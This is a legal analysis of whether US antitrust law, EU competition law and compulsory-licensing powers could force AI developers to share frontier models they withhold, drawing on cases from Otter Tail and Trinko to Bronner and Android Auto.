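*Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973) involved a single company that sold electricity in hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns decided to run their own local systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power over its lines. The Supreme Court held that the company had illegally used its control of transmission to protect its local monopolies.

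Lower courts developed the essential-facilities doctrine from cases like these. The standard test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), in which AT&T had refused to connect a long-distance competitor to its local telephone networks. The appeals court listed four elements:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
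4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985) is the furthest the Supreme Court has gone in holding a company liable for refusing to deal with a rival. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It kept demanding a larger share of the proceeds, then cancelled the ticket. The smaller company in effect offered to buy its rival's tickets at full retail price, but the larger one refused. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because a jury could conclude that it had given up profitable sales to hurt a competitor.

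### *Trinko* and *Novell*

*Trinko* narrowed these exceptions. A 1996 law required Verizon to let competitors use parts of its telephone network. After competitors complained that Verizon was failing to fill their orders, regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act.

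The Court rejected the claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never dealt with its competitors voluntarily, so its poor service didn't suggest that it was giving up profits to hurt them. The defendants in *Aspen Skiing* and *Otter Tail* had also refused to sell competitors something they already sold to others, whereas the services at issue in *Trinko* existed "only deep within the bowels of Verizon". A model kept for internal use is similar to those services because the developer doesn't sell it to anyone.

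Scalia gave three general reasons for caution about forced sharing: it can discourage both the monopolist and its rival from investing, it makes judges set prices and other terms, which they do badly, and it brings competitors together to negotiate, which can help them collude. The Court noted that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need "either to recognize it or to repudiate it". It said only that the doctrine could not help where competitors already had access, as they did under the 1996 law.

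Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, gave the clearest modern statement of what is left of liability for refusing to deal in *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation* (Gorsuch 2013). In June 1994, Microsoft gave outside software companies a test version of Windows 95, with details of the interfaces that would let their programs use its built-in functions. That October it withdrew its support for some of those interfaces. Bill Gates wrote in an email that this would give Microsoft Office "a real advantage". Novell, which then owned the word processor WordPerfect, had to write replacement code and released its Windows 95 programs nine months after Windows 95 itself. It claimed that the delay had permanently damaged its business.

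A jury trial ended without a verdict. JD Supra reports that eleven of the twelve jurors favoured Novell. The trial judge then ruled for Microsoft, and Gorsuch's court agreed. A plaintiff must show at least two things:

- The monopolist ended a voluntary and presumably profitable course of dealing with its competitor.
- Ending it meant giving up short-term profit in a way that would be irrational except for the harm to competition.

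Novell met the first requirement because Microsoft had dealt with it voluntarily, but it failed the second because Microsoft expected its refusal to increase Office sales. Gorsuch counted profits across the whole company, so any loss on Windows didn't matter if Office made up for it. He also held that wanting to hurt a competitor isn't illegal in itself.

*Novell* binds courts in only a few western states. OpenAI and Anthropic are in California, where the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals applies a similar rule. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Qualcomm over its refusal to license patents to competing chipmakers. The court described *Aspen Skiing* as requiring that a firm ended voluntary and profitable dealing, that its only conceivable purpose was to gain in the long run by excluding competition, and that it already sells the product to similar customers.

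### Secret innovations and intellectual property

*Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979) is closer to the situation of a developer that withholds a model. In 1972 Kodak introduced a pocket camera and a new film format. Berkey, which made competing cameras, argued that Kodak should have told camera makers about the format in advance so they could have compatible products ready. The appeals court rejected this argument, holding that even a monopolist may normally keep its innovations secret and that competitors have to catch up by their own efforts once the product is out.

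The judges in *Berkey* were considering a camera that Kodak would soon sell. Competitors could then buy it and take it apart, just as followers study a released model. They can't do this with a model that stays inside the company, so the court's reasoning applies less well to a withheld model. But a court seems unlikely to impose a duty to disclose uncommercialised research because of that difference.

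Intellectual property gives the developer another defence. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the Tenth Circuit joined two other appeals courts in treating intellectual property rights as a presumptively valid reason to refuse to deal, in a dispute over electronic versions of pilots' navigation charts. The Ninth Circuit is a little less protective. In *Image Technical Services v. Eastman Kodak* (1997), Kodak refused to sell photocopier parts to independent repair firms and cited its patents. The court accepted the presumption but found that Kodak was using the patents as a pretext, partly because its own parts manager had testified that he never thought about them.

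Developers protect model weights mainly as trade secrets, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers numbers that a training program produced. A developer therefore can't be certain of getting the full presumption, though it could still argue that it is protecting an expensive secret.

### The law applied to three kinds of withholding

| Issue | Never offered to anyone | Sold, then withdrawn from rivals | Sold with limits on building competitors |
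|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Hard to define, since nobody buys the model | Access to frontier models | Access to frontier models |
| Monopoly power | No sales from which to infer it | Doubtful while close rivals sell | Doubtful, though similar terms at several companies could matter |
| Prior dealing | None | Yes | Less important if the limits restrict what customers may do |
| Sacrifice of profit | None if exclusive use earns more | Possible if a rival offers full price | Less important, for the same reason |
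| Safety as a reason | Strong unless it is a pretext | Weaker if other customers keep access | Depends on what the limits prevent |
| Likely result | Fails | Fails today, but could succeed against a dominant developer | Fails today, but hidden limits are riskier |

A court defines a market by asking which products customers would switch to if the price rose. Business customers for frontier models can switch between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which together receive almost 90% of business spending by Menlo Ventures' estimate. The Ninth Circuit said in *Image Technical* that courts generally require a market share of at least 65% to show market power. One of the three could reach 65% only if the other two had less than 25% between them. Prices don't suggest a monopoly either, since OpenAI cut its price with GPT-6.2 Astra.

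A plaintiff could propose a narrower market, such as models able to find unknown flaws in well-protected software. One developer might have a monopoly in that market, but perhaps not for long, since GPT-5.5 arrived soon after Mythos Preview. A claim of attempted monopolization requires a dangerous probability of monopoly, not an existing one. Such a claim might fit a developer that uses a secret model to take over a downstream market such as coding tools, but the plaintiff would still have to prove anticompetitive conduct.

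If a developer has never offered a model to anyone, a refusal-to-deal claim over that model fails even if the developer is a monopolist, because there is no prior dealing. A competitor might reply that the developer has sold each new model for years, and that withholding this one ends an established practice. *Novell* slightly supports this argument, since Gorsuch counted Microsoft's sharing of unreleased software as a course of dealing. But Microsoft had shared that software with Novell, while the competitor has never had access to the withheld model. A court would probably find that the dealings covered only the older models, especially if the developer still sells them.

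Because the test requires sacrificed profit, a company is, oddly, safer from this kind of suit the more it profits from keeping a model to itself. In the illustration used earlier for rivalry, a developer with a 12-month lead gives up $4.8 billion in sales by withholding but gains $6.3 billion from exclusive use, so under *Novell* it has sacrificed nothing. The plaintiff's best reply would be that the developer gives up $1.2 billion in the first three months and gets nothing back in that time. The developer would answer that it was building products, which is an ordinary reason to wait for a profit.

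An essential-facilities claim doesn't require prior dealing, but it does require that competitors can't reasonably duplicate the facility. A claim for access to a withheld model would probably fail that test, because followers have repeatedly matched leading models within months, whereas AT&T's local networks had taken decades to build. A competitor would have a better argument if the leader gained a permanent lead. The competitor would still have to describe the secret model well enough to survive a motion to dismiss, which normally comes before a plaintiff can demand internal documents.

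Anthropic has already cut off OpenAI's and xAI's access to its models. Suppose a developer with 80% of the market withdrew its model from a competitor that offered to pay the list price, but kept selling it to everyone else. Those facts would be close to *Aspen Skiing*, and a court ordering the developer to resume sales could use the list price. In the actual market, a competitor that loses one supplier can buy from another, so it would struggle to prove that the first supplier has monopoly power.

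The developer has a good defence if a competitor could use the model for distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs. The advantage the competitor gains may be worth more than its payments to the developer, so refusing the sale can be profitable even if it drives no one out of business. The defence would be less convincing if the competitor only wanted the model for a use such as customer support.

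The leading developers forbid customers to use their services to build competing models, and Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with frontier development. The U.S. Department of Justice distinguished outright refusals to deal from refusals with conditions attached, such as exclusivity, in a 2008 report that it withdrew the following year. Conditions can interfere with a customer's other business, which courts are more willing to examine than an outright refusal. A term that kept customers from buying a competitor's model would be the clearest problem. A ban on training with a model's outputs is milder because customers can still buy from anyone.

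In 1949, the Supreme Court struck down Standard Oil of California's exclusive contracts with petrol stations, and took into account that the company's competitors used similar contracts. Plaintiffs could use this to argue that one developer's ban does more harm when other developers have the same ban. But the statute in that case covers goods, and probably doesn't cover an online service.

Hidden limits carry more legal risk than open ones. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), an appeals court held that Microsoft had broken Section 2 by deceiving software developers about whether programs written with its Java tools would run only on Windows. A dominant AI developer that secretly gave competitors worse answers could face a similar claim. Such a claim against Anthropic would have been weak even if it had held a monopoly, because it had disclosed Fable 5's hidden limits and quickly made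 them visible.

A firm that acts alone in withholding a model for safety reasons doesn't have to persuade a court that its decision was correct. *Aspen Skiing* allows a refusal that has valid business reasons, and under *Novell* almost any genuine reason means the refusal was not irrational. The plaintiff would need evidence that safety was a pretext, such as emails about hurting a competitor together with the lack of any real risk assessment. It might also quote Anthropic's statement that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, but a developer can reasonably think its staff are less likely to misuse a model than millions of customers are.

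### Agreements to withhold

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The offence is the agreement itself, so companies can break this law without being monopolists. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or restrict output, without a full study of their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

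*Associated Press v. United States* (1945) shows how much easier it is to win a refusal-to-deal case when competitors act together. The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. Its rules stopped members from selling news to outsiders and let them make it hard for local competitors to join. The Supreme Court found the rules illegal even though other news agencies existed and a newspaper could survive without the Associated Press. It ordered the association to stop counting competition with a member against an applicant.

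If three developers gave each other access to their withheld models for security research and shut out everyone else, a court could order them to admit a fourth on equal terms. In *Trinko*, Scalia distinguished *Associated Press* and *Terminal Railroad* because a court in such cases only has to make the group admit the outsider and doesn't have to work out a market price. Such an order is one of the few ways antitrust law might get a competitor access to a model that nobody has ever sold.

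A court order ending a simple agreement among developers not to release models would restore the commercial pressure to sell, but each developer could still withhold its own model.

Safety is also a weaker defence for companies acting together than for one acting alone. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. An agreement to share information about a dangerous flaw would carry much less legal risk, since it leaves each company free to decide what to sell.

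A current class action in California tests this part of the law. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed it. The subscribers say that an agreement to slow down reduces the value of what they pay for. They don't object to each company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument is close to the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

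Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that in November the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case, a procedural ruling. The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement, because publicly supporting an idea does not commit a company to limiting anything. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since the essay.

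Parallel decisions are legal if each company makes its own, but independent decisions can be hard to distinguish from coordinated ones. On 14 November, another judge in the same federal district let a suit proceed against the memory-chip makers Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which are accused of conspiring to restrict supply. The companies said they had only watched each other and responded. Judge Noël Wise wrote that the allegations were "more akin to hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). The allegations included simultaneous production cuts and a coordinated end to older products. If several AI developers stopped releasing models soon after calling for common limits, plaintiffs would use those calls as evidence of coordination.

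### Exemptions and investigations

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Amodei's essay had asked only for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

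Officials have been sceptical of calls for AI antitrust exemptions. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His predecessor, Lina Khan, and a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Jonathan Kanter, think existing law is enough. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

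Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the department is considering new guidance. One model is a 2014 cybersecurity policy, which reassured companies that they could exchange technical information about threats, rather than information about prices, output or plans. Release dates and the pace of development look more like output and plans. Guidance also wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the California suit.

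The FTC's best-known AI investigation of 2026 is about consumer protection. It concerns the risks that increasingly autonomous AI systems pose to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October the agency sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It is reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and it also plans to question top executives (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Since an unreleased model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face, the FTC could learn a good deal about withheld models from the documents. But nothing reported so far suggests that the agency is asking whether withholding them harms competition.

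An earlier FTC inquiry, from 2024, did concern competition. It examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Shishene Jing, who worked on it at the FTC, writes in ProMarket that the agency found investments effectively tied to spending on the investors' cloud services. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026), the FTC had filed no complaint over these partnerships as of May 2026, and the government had withdrawn its guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a judge dismissed the antitrust claim in a suit by ChatGPT users over Microsoft's exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI.

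These inquiries all deal with what AI developers buy. When Gail Slater ran the antitrust division, she said it would look for conduct that "forecloses access to key inputs", according to CNA's *Trump's AI plan supports antitrust enforcement, DOJ official says*. A frontier model is a key input for the companies that build products on it, so an enforcer could apply the same idea to models on sale. *Trinko* would be an obstacle to applying it to a model that was never on sale.

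### Arguments for reviving the doctrine

Critics of *Trinko* think courts now trust monopolists too much. Shulman (2010), in *Refusals to Deal*, notes that the law once placed "rather stringent limits" on what monopolists could do. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) objects to the assumption that pursuing monopoly profits drives innovation, which leads judges to defer to a monopolist's choice of whom to deal with. The *Trinko* opinion also quotes *Colgate* without its condition about creating or maintaining a monopoly, which makes the right to refuse look broader than it was in 1919.

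The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked the full appeals court to reconsider *Novell*, objecting to the sacrificed-profit test because a refusal can be profitable and still protect a monopoly. Gorsuch had conceded that monopolists can harm competition while making money, but he preferred to let some harmful refusals go unpunished because he thought the alternative would encourage collusion and turn judges into central planners. That trade-off looks worse for withheld models, because the refusals that would worry people most are the profitable ones.

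*Trinko* may contain the best argument for treating AI differently. Two regulators could already order Verizon to share its network and punish it if it didn't, so the U.S. Supreme Court saw little for antitrust law to add. The Court said that the benefits of antitrust law outweigh its disadvantages where nothing in the regulatory scheme serves the same function. No regulator has a general power to make an AI developer share a model with its competitors, and the state transparency laws deal with catastrophic risk, not competition.

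A court could act on this argument without overruling *Trinko* by applying the *MCI* test when a dominant developer sells a model to everyone except its competitors. The court could use the developer's published prices and terms, which would remove much of the worry about judges acting as central planners. For a model that was never on sale, a judge would have to decide the form of access, its price and the required safeguards, then revise the order for each new version. The process might also take many years. In *Novell*, Microsoft withdrew the interfaces in 1994, Novell sued in 2004, and the appeal ended in 2013.

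## European competition law and proposed access rules

A competitor that wants access to a developer's model would have a better chance in Europe than in the United States, where a refusal-to-deal claim usually requires showing that the developer had dealt with the competitor before and sacrificed profit by refusing. European law requires neither, but it sets a strict test for making a company share something it built purely for its own use. The Digital Markets Act and proposals for AI "neutrality" apply without proof of abuse, but mainly to companies that already offer a service.

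### Why a claim is easier in Europe

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. Holding one is legal, as in America, but the bar for dominance is lower. EU courts presume that a company with half of a market is dominant, while the Ninth Circuit's usual minimum is 65%. The European Commission, which enforces the article, issued new guidelines on 3 September 2026. They treat a share below 40% as a sign, though not a guarantee, that a company isn't dominant, according to Mondaq's *EU Article 102 Guidelines*. By Menlo Ventures' estimate for 2025, Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to AI models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those figures are not specific to Europe. Under the EU's lower bar, Anthropic would at least have to argue that a share means little when the lead changes so often.

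The Commission can also investigate an industry without suspecting any particular company, and it can demand documents. These powers would help with a secret model, which a private plaintiff might be unable to describe. If the Commission finds an abuse, it can order the company to provide access and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 102 covers abuse by "one or more" companies, so the Commission could in theory treat several developers as jointly dominant. It would have to show that they could observe one another's conduct, that each expected retaliation if it departed from their common policy, and that outsiders couldn't disrupt that policy. It probably couldn't show the first if the developers hid their best models from each other.

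### The conditions for a duty to supply

European courts developed most of the conditions in four cases:

| Case | What the dominant company refused | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Magill* (1995) | Broadcasters in Ireland and Britain would not license their weekly programme listings to a publisher that wanted to print one guide to all channels | They had to license the listings |
| *Bronner* (1998) | An Austrian newspaper group would not deliver a small competitor's paper through its national home-delivery network | No duty to deliver it |
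| *IMS Health* (2004) | A company that sold data on medicine sales in Germany would not license its map of 1,860 sales areas to a competitor | The Court of Justice set the conditions and left the decision to a German court |
| *Microsoft* (2007) | Microsoft would not give makers of competing server software the information they needed to work fully with Windows | It had to provide the information and pay a €497 million fine |

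A company that asks for access has to meet these conditions:

1. The input is indispensable. Bronner could sell his newspaper by post and through shops and kiosks, and it didn't matter that these were less convenient. It also wasn't enough that his paper was too small to pay for its own delivery network. He had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for newspapers with a circulation like the dominant group's.
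2. The refusal would eliminate competition in a neighbouring market. In *Microsoft*, the judges accepted a risk to all *effective* competition, so a few survivors in small niches wouldn't have saved the company.
3. If intellectual property protects the input, the refusal blocks a new product that consumers want. Nobody in Ireland sold a weekly guide to all channels before *Magill*. In *Microsoft*, it was enough that the refusal limited technical development.
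4. The dominant company has no objective justification.

A claimant can meet all four conditions even if the company has never sold the input. In *IMS Health*, the Court of Justice held that a potential or even hypothetical market for the input is enough, as long as other businesses need it and want to buy it. This is the clearest contrast with *Trinko*, in which Verizon benefited from never having sold the services at issue to the public. A refusal can also be abusive even if it is profitable, so a developer could not defend itself just by showing that it earns more by keeping a model to itself than by selling access.

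### The *Android Auto* judgment

In 2018, the Italian energy group Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging points for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's built-in screen. Google refused, first saying it had no template for such apps, then citing security and the resources a new template would need. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

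According to *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, a set of slides by Commission lawyer Castillo de la Torre (2025), the authority had tried to fit the case to *Bronner* by reasoning that drivers had no other safe and convenient way to use the app. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead ruled that access need not be indispensable if the company developed its platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it" and access would make the app more attractive, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). Refusing access can harm competition even if the app keeps growing without it.

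Google could still justify its refusal if a template would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if building one was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to build the template within a reasonable time, for appropriate payment, so the duty to give access can include engineering work.

The Court kept the strict test for infrastructure that a company develops only for itself. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) attributes this to the burden that forced sharing puts on property, freedom of contract and the incentive to invest. Ashurst adds that the strict test applies only if the company owns the infrastructure.

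### A model kept for internal use

*Bronner* would apply to a model that a developer trains for its own staff and never opens to anyone. The models that other developers sell would be inferior but usable alternatives, like the kiosks in *Bronner*. Competitors about as large as the leader have matched past models within months. A competitor with a tenth of the leader's computing power could not win by showing that it could not afford to build the model itself.

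The follower would also need to identify a neighbouring market. If the developer used the model to build a coding tool, other makers of coding tools could argue they were about to lose all their customers. If the developer used it only for AI research, the claimant would probably have to point to the market for released models, where competition is still strong. As in America, fear of political power alone would not support a claim.

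The new-product condition favours companies that want to do something different with the model. A company planning a medical tool that the developer didn't offer would have a better claim than one that wanted to copy the developer's coding tool. The developer might not hold copyright in the weights, but in *Microsoft* the judges assumed that secret technical information deserved the same protection as intellectual property.

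The law is less clear when a developer builds a model for sale and then decides not to sell it, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-6.1 Astra. A competitor could argue that OpenAI developed the model intending to let others use it. OpenAI could answer that Android Auto was already open to third parties when Enel asked for access. Noerr's *Easier access to non-essential digital platforms and other facilities* treats existing third-party access as evidence that a platform was meant for third parties, and no third party has access to a shelved model. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument, but the judgment doesn't settle the question.

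### A model that others already use

*Android Auto* could make a large difference to a company that loses access to a model already on the market. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool used Anthropic's Claude by default. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to some Claude models. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who cited limited capacity, and co-founder Jared Kaplan, who said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI's purchase then fell through.

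Windsurf later offered more than 20 models from various developers, so it would have struggled to prove that Claude was indispensable. Under *Android Auto*, it could instead have argued that Claude made its tool more attractive and that losing access hindered competition among coding tools. Some frustrated users did leave for competitors. Windsurf would still have had to prove that Anthropic was dominant, and no EU judgment has yet applied the *Android Auto* test to a developer's interface for its models. The comparison with *Android Auto* seems fair, though, because developers sell access through an interface so that others can build on it. The Commission's new guidelines also lend it some support. Skadden's *New EU Dominance Guidelines Target Rebates, Self-Preferencing And Digital Platforms* (2026) warns that companies may face stricter standards when they restrict access to a platform,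 but expects challenges in the EU courts.

It is unclear which of the two tests applies to a restricted release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. A security firm outside that group could argue that Anthropic had opened the model to third parties, so the easier test applied. Anthropic would have had a serious safety justification for refusing access, but if it had given the model to nobody, it could have relied on *Bronner* and would not have needed one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a dominant developer not to share a model with partners at all.

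### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids this kind of case-by-case argument by imposing a fixed list of duties. The Commission designates a large company as a "gatekeeper" for particular services, such as a search engine, operating system, app store or browser, and the company then has six months to comply. It must, for example, let other companies' products work with its operating system, and it may not unfairly rank its own products above theirs. A gatekeeper in search must also share data with competing search engines on fair terms.

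By April 2026, the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. According to a white paper from ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, the Act doesn't cover a standalone AI company, however important, unless its product fits one of the listed kinds of service.

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that the Digital Markets Act does not need amending "at this stage". But the Commission promises to consider whether some AI services are virtual assistants, a category already in the Act, and whether to update gatekeepers' duties. An accompanying Commission staff document also leaves open a market investigation into adding AI services as a new category. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking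 the winners*, write that the Commission recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI, which makes its position sound more final than it was.

Some respondents to the Commission's consultation on the Digital Markets Act wanted gatekeepers to transfer model parameters to competitors. This was the only suggestion in the review that would have required companies to hand over weights, and the Commission did not adopt it. Even that duty might not apply to a withheld model, because the Act regulates services that a company provides to others, and a model that only its developer uses is not such a service.

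Android may be the closest thing to an exception under the current Act. Google must let other developers' products work with the hardware and software features that Android controls. If Google built a model into Android for its own assistant and offered it nowhere else, competitors might demand access to it as one of those features. They could not make that argument about a model that Google used only for research.

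So far, the DMA has done more to help AI companies get data than to make them share their models. Under a July 2026 decision, chatbots that search the web can qualify for Google's search data, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. In August, the Commission designated ChatGPT under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires audits and risk assessments but doesn't make OpenAI share its models.

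Britain has a similar regime, under which its Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025. The designation covered Google's AI-written search summaries but not its Gemini assistant.

### The neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan wrote *AI Neutrality* for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University. They want Congress to treat AI developers somewhat like telephone companies, which may not favour one customer over another without good reason. Their draft law would bind anyone who offers a foundation model, meaning a general model that others can adapt to many tasks, and anyone who owns or controls such a provider. There is no minimum size and no need to prove dominance. The main provisions are:

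- A provider may not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in price, access, speed, reliability or "version availability".
- This applies even when one of the customers belongs to the provider, invests in it or has some other partnership with it.
- A provider may not favour such affiliates when computing power is scarce, charge customers for switching to another model, or use a customer's private business information to compete with it.
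- It must publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

The draft would not cover a company that stopped offering models altogether, but it would still cover a developer that sold last year's model and withheld the new one. If Anthropic gave a new model to Claude Code but not to competing coding tools, the makers of those tools could invoke "version availability" to demand the same version. This would remove much of the profit from keeping the best model for in-house products.

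The argument would be much weaker if the model were used only by Anthropic's researchers. Ramzanali and Rajan extend the principle to a provider's "own uses" in their introduction, but they describe a rule for developers that open an interface to outsiders, and their examples of unfair treatment involve models already on sale. A court would probably not treat a research team as a customer of its own employer.

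The draft could also complicate releasing a model to only selected organisations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and all three received Mythos Preview. An excluded security company could say that Anthropic had favoured its investors. Anthropic could reply that the three are not in a similar position to everyone else, because much of the world's software runs on their operating systems and cloud services.

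### Investment and dangerous uses

The standard objection to forced access, in Europe as in *Trinko*, is that it discourages investment. Gatekeepers and their allies told the Commission that competition in AI is already strong and that new rules would be premature. Others argue that no leader can exploit its customers for long when a better model may arrive at any time. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a market can have a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader profits from a few months of dominance and gains lasting advantages. They also point out that a provider could still charge more for better service. These replies are reasonable where they concern companies that build on models, but they don't show how much forced access would reduce developers' spending on training.

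Neutrality could also make withholding more attractive. In the earlier illustration, withholding broke even with a seven-month lead. If neutrality reduced the monthly profit from selling from $400 million to $350 million, and the other figures ($700 million from exclusive use and a three-month delay) stayed the same, the break-even lead would fall to six months:

700 × 3 ÷ (700 − 350) = 6

But if the developer also had to supply competing products with the same version, its exclusive profit would shrink. Once that profit fell to $350 million, withholding would never pay. A neutrality law could therefore discourage withholding if it covered the developer's own products, but encourage it if it left them out.

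Another objection is that developers need to be free to turn away dangerous customers. The Vanderbilt draft lets a provider refuse companies under a foreign adversary's control or on government security lists, and lets it act against malicious or illegal use. The draft is less clear on whether a provider could refuse a lawful customer whose product would make misuse easier, or an American competitor that wants to distil the model.

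European judges have been wary of dominant companies that cite safety. In *Hilti* (1991), a nail-gun manufacturer argued that competitors' nails were dangerous in its tools. The court answered that Britain had product-safety laws and officials to enforce them, and that it was not Hilti's job to drive out products it considered unsafe. An AI developer would have a stronger case, because the danger would come from its own model and no regulator checks every customer. In *Android Auto*, the Court accepted security as a justification for refusing access, but it was discussing the security of the platform. A model could be secure and still help customers break into other people's computers. A court would probably accept this wider danger as a reason to refuse, but the developer would have to produce evidence of it.

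### Could a developer have to start selling?

Article 102 is the only one of these rules that could make a developer start supplying a model it had used only for research. The best precedent is *Magill*, in which the Court of Justice upheld an order requiring broadcasters to let other publishers print their full weekly television listings. The broadcasters had let newspapers print daily listings, but had never let another publisher print the full weekly ones.

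A similar order against an AI developer would require unusual facts. Suppose a developer dominates the European market for frontier models and uses a far better private model to run a cybersecurity service. Three years later, equally rich competitors have failed to build anything comparable, and other security firms are going out of business. One of those firms wants the model for a new product that would protect hospital equipment, and the developer offers no such product. The firm would have a serious claim, but it might not survive long enough to win. Enel's dispute began in 2018, and the Court of Justice didn't rule until 2025. The Italian court then still had to apply the ruling.

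The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into Meta's ban on other companies' AI assistants in WhatsApp, and by February 2026 it had told Meta it might order the company to let them back in. But restoring access that companies recently had is easier to justify as a temporary step than opening a secret model for the first time. If the Commission ordered a developer to open such a model and later lost the case, it could withdraw the access, but competitors would keep whatever they had learned from the model's outputs.

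## Compulsory licensing and emergency powers

The United States government also has powers that don't require proof that a developer dominates a market. It can license some patents against the owner's wishes, use others without asking, and require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers. Congress wrote these powers for inventions, factories and raw materials, and there is no public record of anyone using them to obtain a model's weights.

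### March-in rights

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. In exchange, the agency that paid for the research can "march in", which means making the owner license the invention to another applicant on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. It needs one of four grounds:

- The owner isn't taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
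- The owner isn't meeting health or safety needs.
- The owner isn't meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
- The holder of an exclusive licence has broken a commitment to manufacture in the United States.

The first ground could apply to a company that uses an invention only internally, because the Act defines practical use to include making the invention's benefits available to the public on reasonable terms. But the Act covers only patentable inventions from federally funded work. Frontier developers train their models mainly with private money, and a set of weights probably isn't a patentable invention. At most, an agency could license a training method that came out of a federal grant, which the patent would already have made public.

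No agency used its march-in power in the Bayh-Dole Act's first 45 years. The National Institutes of Health rejected several petitions, most of them about drug prices. In August 2025, the Commerce Department told Harvard that it was starting the march-in process for the university's patents, during a much wider dispute between Harvard and the administration.

### Government use of patents and copyrights

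Section 1498 of Title 28 of the United States Code lets any federal agency, or a contractor acting for the government with its consent, use a patented invention without the owner's permission. It applies no matter who paid for the research, and it doesn't require an emergency. The owner can't get a court order to stop the use and can only sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The section has a similar rule for copyright.

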